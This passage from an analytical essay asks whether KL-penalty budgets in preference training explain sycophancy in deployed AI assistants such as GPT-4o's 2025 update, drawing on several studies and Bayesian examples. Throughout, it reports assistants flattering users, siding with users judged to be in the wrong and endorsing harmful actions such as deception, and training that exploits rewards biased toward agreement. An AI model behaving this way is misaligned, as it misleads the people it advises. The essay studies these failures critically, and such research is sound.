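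The answer for GPT-4o therefore depends on the net reward for agreement, the strength of any KL penalty, and how sycophantic the reference model was. OpenAI's accounts give none of these. If the reference was a supervised fine-tuned model that rarely flattered users, a tight KL budget might have prevented most of the damage. If it was GG, a tight budget would have kept HH close to a model that was already too sycophantic.

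Choosing among finished candidates, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, could also have increased sycophancy without changing any run's KL. Suppose five candidates have the same KL from the same reference model but differ in sycophancy, and sycophancy has a correlation of 0.5 with user ratings. If both are normally distributed, the top-rated candidate will on average be 0.58 standard deviations more sycophantic than the group's average. A tighter KL budget might make the candidates more alike, which would reduce this effect.

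### Sycophancy and length in other assistants

Production models other than GPT-4o have also been sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 production models from seven developers on requests for personal advice. The models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. They also endorsed 47 percent of statements describing harmful actions, such as deceiving someone.

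The measurements have limits. In their preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to answer the Reddit posts with one of two verdicts, so they couldn't hedge or ask a question. On the other two datasets, the main measure left out neutral and implicit responses, which left the typical model with 885 usable answers to 3,027 advice questions. The researchers did not examine how the models were trained. They tested a GPT-4o version from November 2024, so their results also don't show what changed in April 2025.

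*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures excess length on 304 prompts written to need only a very short answer. The prompts are unclear messages such as a single emoji, factual questions such as who wrote *1984*, and requests for one line of code. For each prompt, the paper counts the characters a model writes beyond a minimal sufficient answer. It then takes the median for each type of prompt and averages the three.

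The 76 entries, which include some models twice, with reasoning on and off, ranged from 23 extra characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for Z.ai's GLM-4.5. The later GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 scored 931 and 66. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier (correlation 0.21).

The benchmark provides no evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo is brief because of a tight KL budget, or that GLM improved because Z.ai tightened one. Borisov and colleagues had no information about how far any model had moved from its reference, and they based their suggestion that preference training causes the extra length on earlier research. The rankings also depend on the type of prompt. GPT-4o wrote fewer extra characters than Claude Opus 4.5 on unclear messages (58 versus 218) but more on code (396 versus 23).

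A developer can measure its own assistant in real use. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026 and used a classifier to find those in which people sought personal guidance. According to the results quoted by Willison (2026), 9 percent of these conversations included sycophantic behavior, rising to 25 percent for those about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. After Anthropic added training data on personal guidance, the rate in relationship conversations was half as high in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. Anthropic knows far more about Claude's training than any outsider, but even it can't isolate the effect of the new data by comparing two successive models, let alone the effect of a KL distance.

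The 9 percent in Anthropic's study and the 51 percent in Cheng and colleagues' measure different things. The first is the share of real conversations in which a classifier found any sycophancy, and the second is the share of verdicts that contradict a Reddit community. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and note that none of this research evaluates how people perceive it. Even if every developer published its KL distances, there would be no agreed measure of sycophancy to compare them with.

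### Influences outside the weights

An assistant's behavior can change while its weights stay the same. On April 27, OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by editing its system prompt, a day before it replaced the model. ChatGPT's answers on Saturday and Monday morning would therefore have differed, even though they came from the same trained policy. OpenAI has since written that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in post-training.

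An assistant's memory of a user can make it more likely to agree with them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models personal advice questions, with and without information from those conversations. A short memory profile of the user raised agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference in GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though providing the conversations themselves raised Llama's agreement by 25 percent.

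Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect with invented users. They gave 14 models about 3,300 messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions between the matching profile and the message, the rate was only 2.4 points above its level with no added context.

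GPT-4o Mini had the same weights and the same KL figures in its training logs with and without the profile. An observer who didn't know about the profile might attribute those 21 points to training. The researchers describe this experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such agreement occurs in normal use.

A product may also combine several models. At launch, GPT-5 used a router to send each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and smaller versions took over when users reached their usage limits. ChatGPT's overall sycophancy was therefore an average over several policies, each with its own distance from a reference policy.

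Filters hide failures more directly. If a model gives a certain kind of harmful answer to one in 100 requests and a filter blocks 95 percent of those answers, users will see one such answer per 2,000 requests. Researchers who test models through a developer's API avoid some of these layers, but not always all of them. Borisov and colleagues sent no system prompt, but Olmo 3.1's written reasoning refers to instructions in a system prompt, which suggests that the software serving the model had added one.

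### Reasoning backward from good and bad behavior

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an observation should change our minds. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Suppose a developer's KL budget is either tight or loose, and its reward has either a slight or a strong bias toward agreement. All four combinations are equally likely at first. A loose budget lets training exploit even a slight bias, and a strong bias causes trouble even under a tight budget.

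| Budget | Bias in the reward | Chance of visible sycophancy | Probability of this case once we see sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | Slight | 20% | 7% |
| Loose | Slight | 80% | 29% |
| Tight | Strong | 80% | 29% |
| Loose | Strong | 95% | 35% |

Seeing sycophancy raises the probability of a loose KL budget from 50 to 64 percent. It raises the probability of a strongly biased reward by the same amount, so it gives no reason to favor either explanation.

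If the developer then reveals that the reward was strongly biased, only the last two rows remain possible, and the probability of a loose budget falls back to 54 percent. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o has a similar effect, because the episode becomes weaker evidence about KL as the explanation about user feedback becomes more convincing.

The result depends heavily on the third row. If the 80 percent there were 5 percent, meaning that a tight budget almost always prevented sycophancy, then given sycophancy and a strongly biased reward, there would be a 95 percent chance that the budget was loose. But people disagree about whether a tight budget can prevent sycophancy when the reward is biased. Those who already believe it can will see the GPT-4o episode as proof of a loose budget, while others will blame a bad reward.

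Good behavior is even harder to interpret. Suppose an assistant with no safeguards would have a 90 percent chance of some gross failure, such as answering in repetitive nonsense. The developer has four safeguards besides the KL penalty: early stopping, filtered data, pre-launch tests and an output filter. Each independently lets through 30 percent of these failures. A working KL penalty would let through 30 percent of the failures that get past the other four, and an ineffective one would let through all of them.

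The four other safeguards alone reduce the chance of failure to 0.7 percent, and a working penalty reduces it further to 0.2 percent. An assistant without gross failures is therefore almost equally likely whether or not the penalty works. If we initially gave the penalty a 50 percent chance of working, seeing no failure would raise that only to 50.1 percent. If the penalty were the only safeguard, the same observation would raise it to 88 percent.

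A gross failure that reached users would be more informative. It would lower the probability that the penalty works from 50 to 23 percent if we were sure that the other four safeguards worked as described, but in practice an outsider would have to doubt all five safeguards.

### How far deployed evidence can go

Sycophancy is worth measuring in real traffic, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, because production is the setting people care about. Results from small experiments may not carry over to it, and no laboratory can reproduce hundreds of millions of people asking for advice. However, these measurements don't separate the effect of a KL budget from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

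A developer could get both realism and control by running an A/B test on two versions that differ only in their KL coefficient and measuring each version's distance from the reference model. The test would need a separate measure of sycophancy, because users' reactions favored the sycophantic model in April 2025.

A fault that appears in many developers' assistants is also informative, because an accident at one company can't explain it. All 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested became more sycophantic when they received a matching profile. But these models come from only five developers, so they are not 14 independent pieces of evidence. The common fault also suggests a common cause, but that cause could be something other than loose KL budgets.

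Human preferences are a plausible common cause. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers as 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use the sycophantic model again. Preference datasets show a weaker and less consistent pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in a dataset designed to represent diverse values. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

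Developers' methods for controlling KL vary more than this fault does. Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO and no explicit penalty, and other developers have used penalties of very different strengths. Llama 3 is nonetheless among the over-affirming models in Cheng and colleagues' sample. This counts slightly against blaming one particular method of KL control, but it is little evidence about distance from the reference model, since different methods can lead to similar distances. The rate of inappropriate agreement also varied widely between models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, from 0.2 to 48 percent without any profile, and a cause common to all developers can't by itself explain that range.

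Evidence from deployed assistants is most useful for refuting sweeping claims. The GPT-4o update refutes the claim that developers' practice in 2025 was enough to prevent serious sycophancy. It does so whatever KL coefficient OpenAI used, because the failure was of OpenAI's whole process, including any KL control, evaluations, expert testers and A/B tests. The model with a rate of 0.2 percent is a counterexample to the claim that every production pipeline yields a highly sycophantic assistant, at least on that benchmark.

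But refuting a claim about practice doesn't refute the corresponding claim about a KL penalty. We don't know whether OpenAI used one in April 2025, and the episode is evidence against penalties only if it did. Even then, it would show that one particular penalty, with one reward and one reference model, was not enough. A defender could still argue that a stronger penalty, one that kept the model half as far from the reference, would have been enough.

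### Claims about pipelines and claims about budgets

A pipeline claim is about the combined result of everything a developer does, including data, rewards, training, selection, prompts and filters. Deployed behavior can test such a claim because the assistant is the pipeline's output. The behavior of one assistant can't test a budget claim, which is about what would happen at a particular KL distance with the rest of the pipeline held fixed, because it comes from a single, unknown distance.

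| Claim | Type | What deployed behavior can do | What else a test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH was more sycophantic than OpenAI intended | Pipeline | Confirm it | Nothing |
| GPT-5 is less sycophantic than GPT-4o | Pipeline | Confirm it with real traffic | An independent grader |
| The new sycophancy reward caused GPT-5's improvement | One component | Lend some support | A GPT-5 trained without that reward |
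| HH would have been acceptable at half its KL | Budget | Neither support nor refute it | HH's KL, and versions at other distances trained on the same reward |
| The KL penalty is why assistants rarely produce nonsense | Budget | Almost nothing | A run without the penalty and with every other safeguard |

Critics who blame sycophancy on a loose KL budget make the same mistake as defenders who credit good behavior to a modest KL penalty. Both use evidence about the whole pipeline to support a claim about the KL budget alone.

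Outsiders are unlikely to fill the gap for GPT-4o. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13. The company said that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But OpenAI may be able to test the budget claim without training anything. If it kept snapshots from the HH training run, it could measure each one's KL from the original reference on prompts that invite flattery, then score each snapshot with the sycophancy evaluations it has built since.

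If sycophancy appeared only in the later snapshots, stopping at a shorter distance would probably have helped. If it rose as soon as training began, a tighter limit on distance would have prevented it only by giving up most of the update. Stopping early and raising β don't always have the same effect, so the snapshots wouldn't show what a stronger penalty would have done. They would still provide a series of known distances matched with known behavior under one reward, which the public record of the episode lacks.
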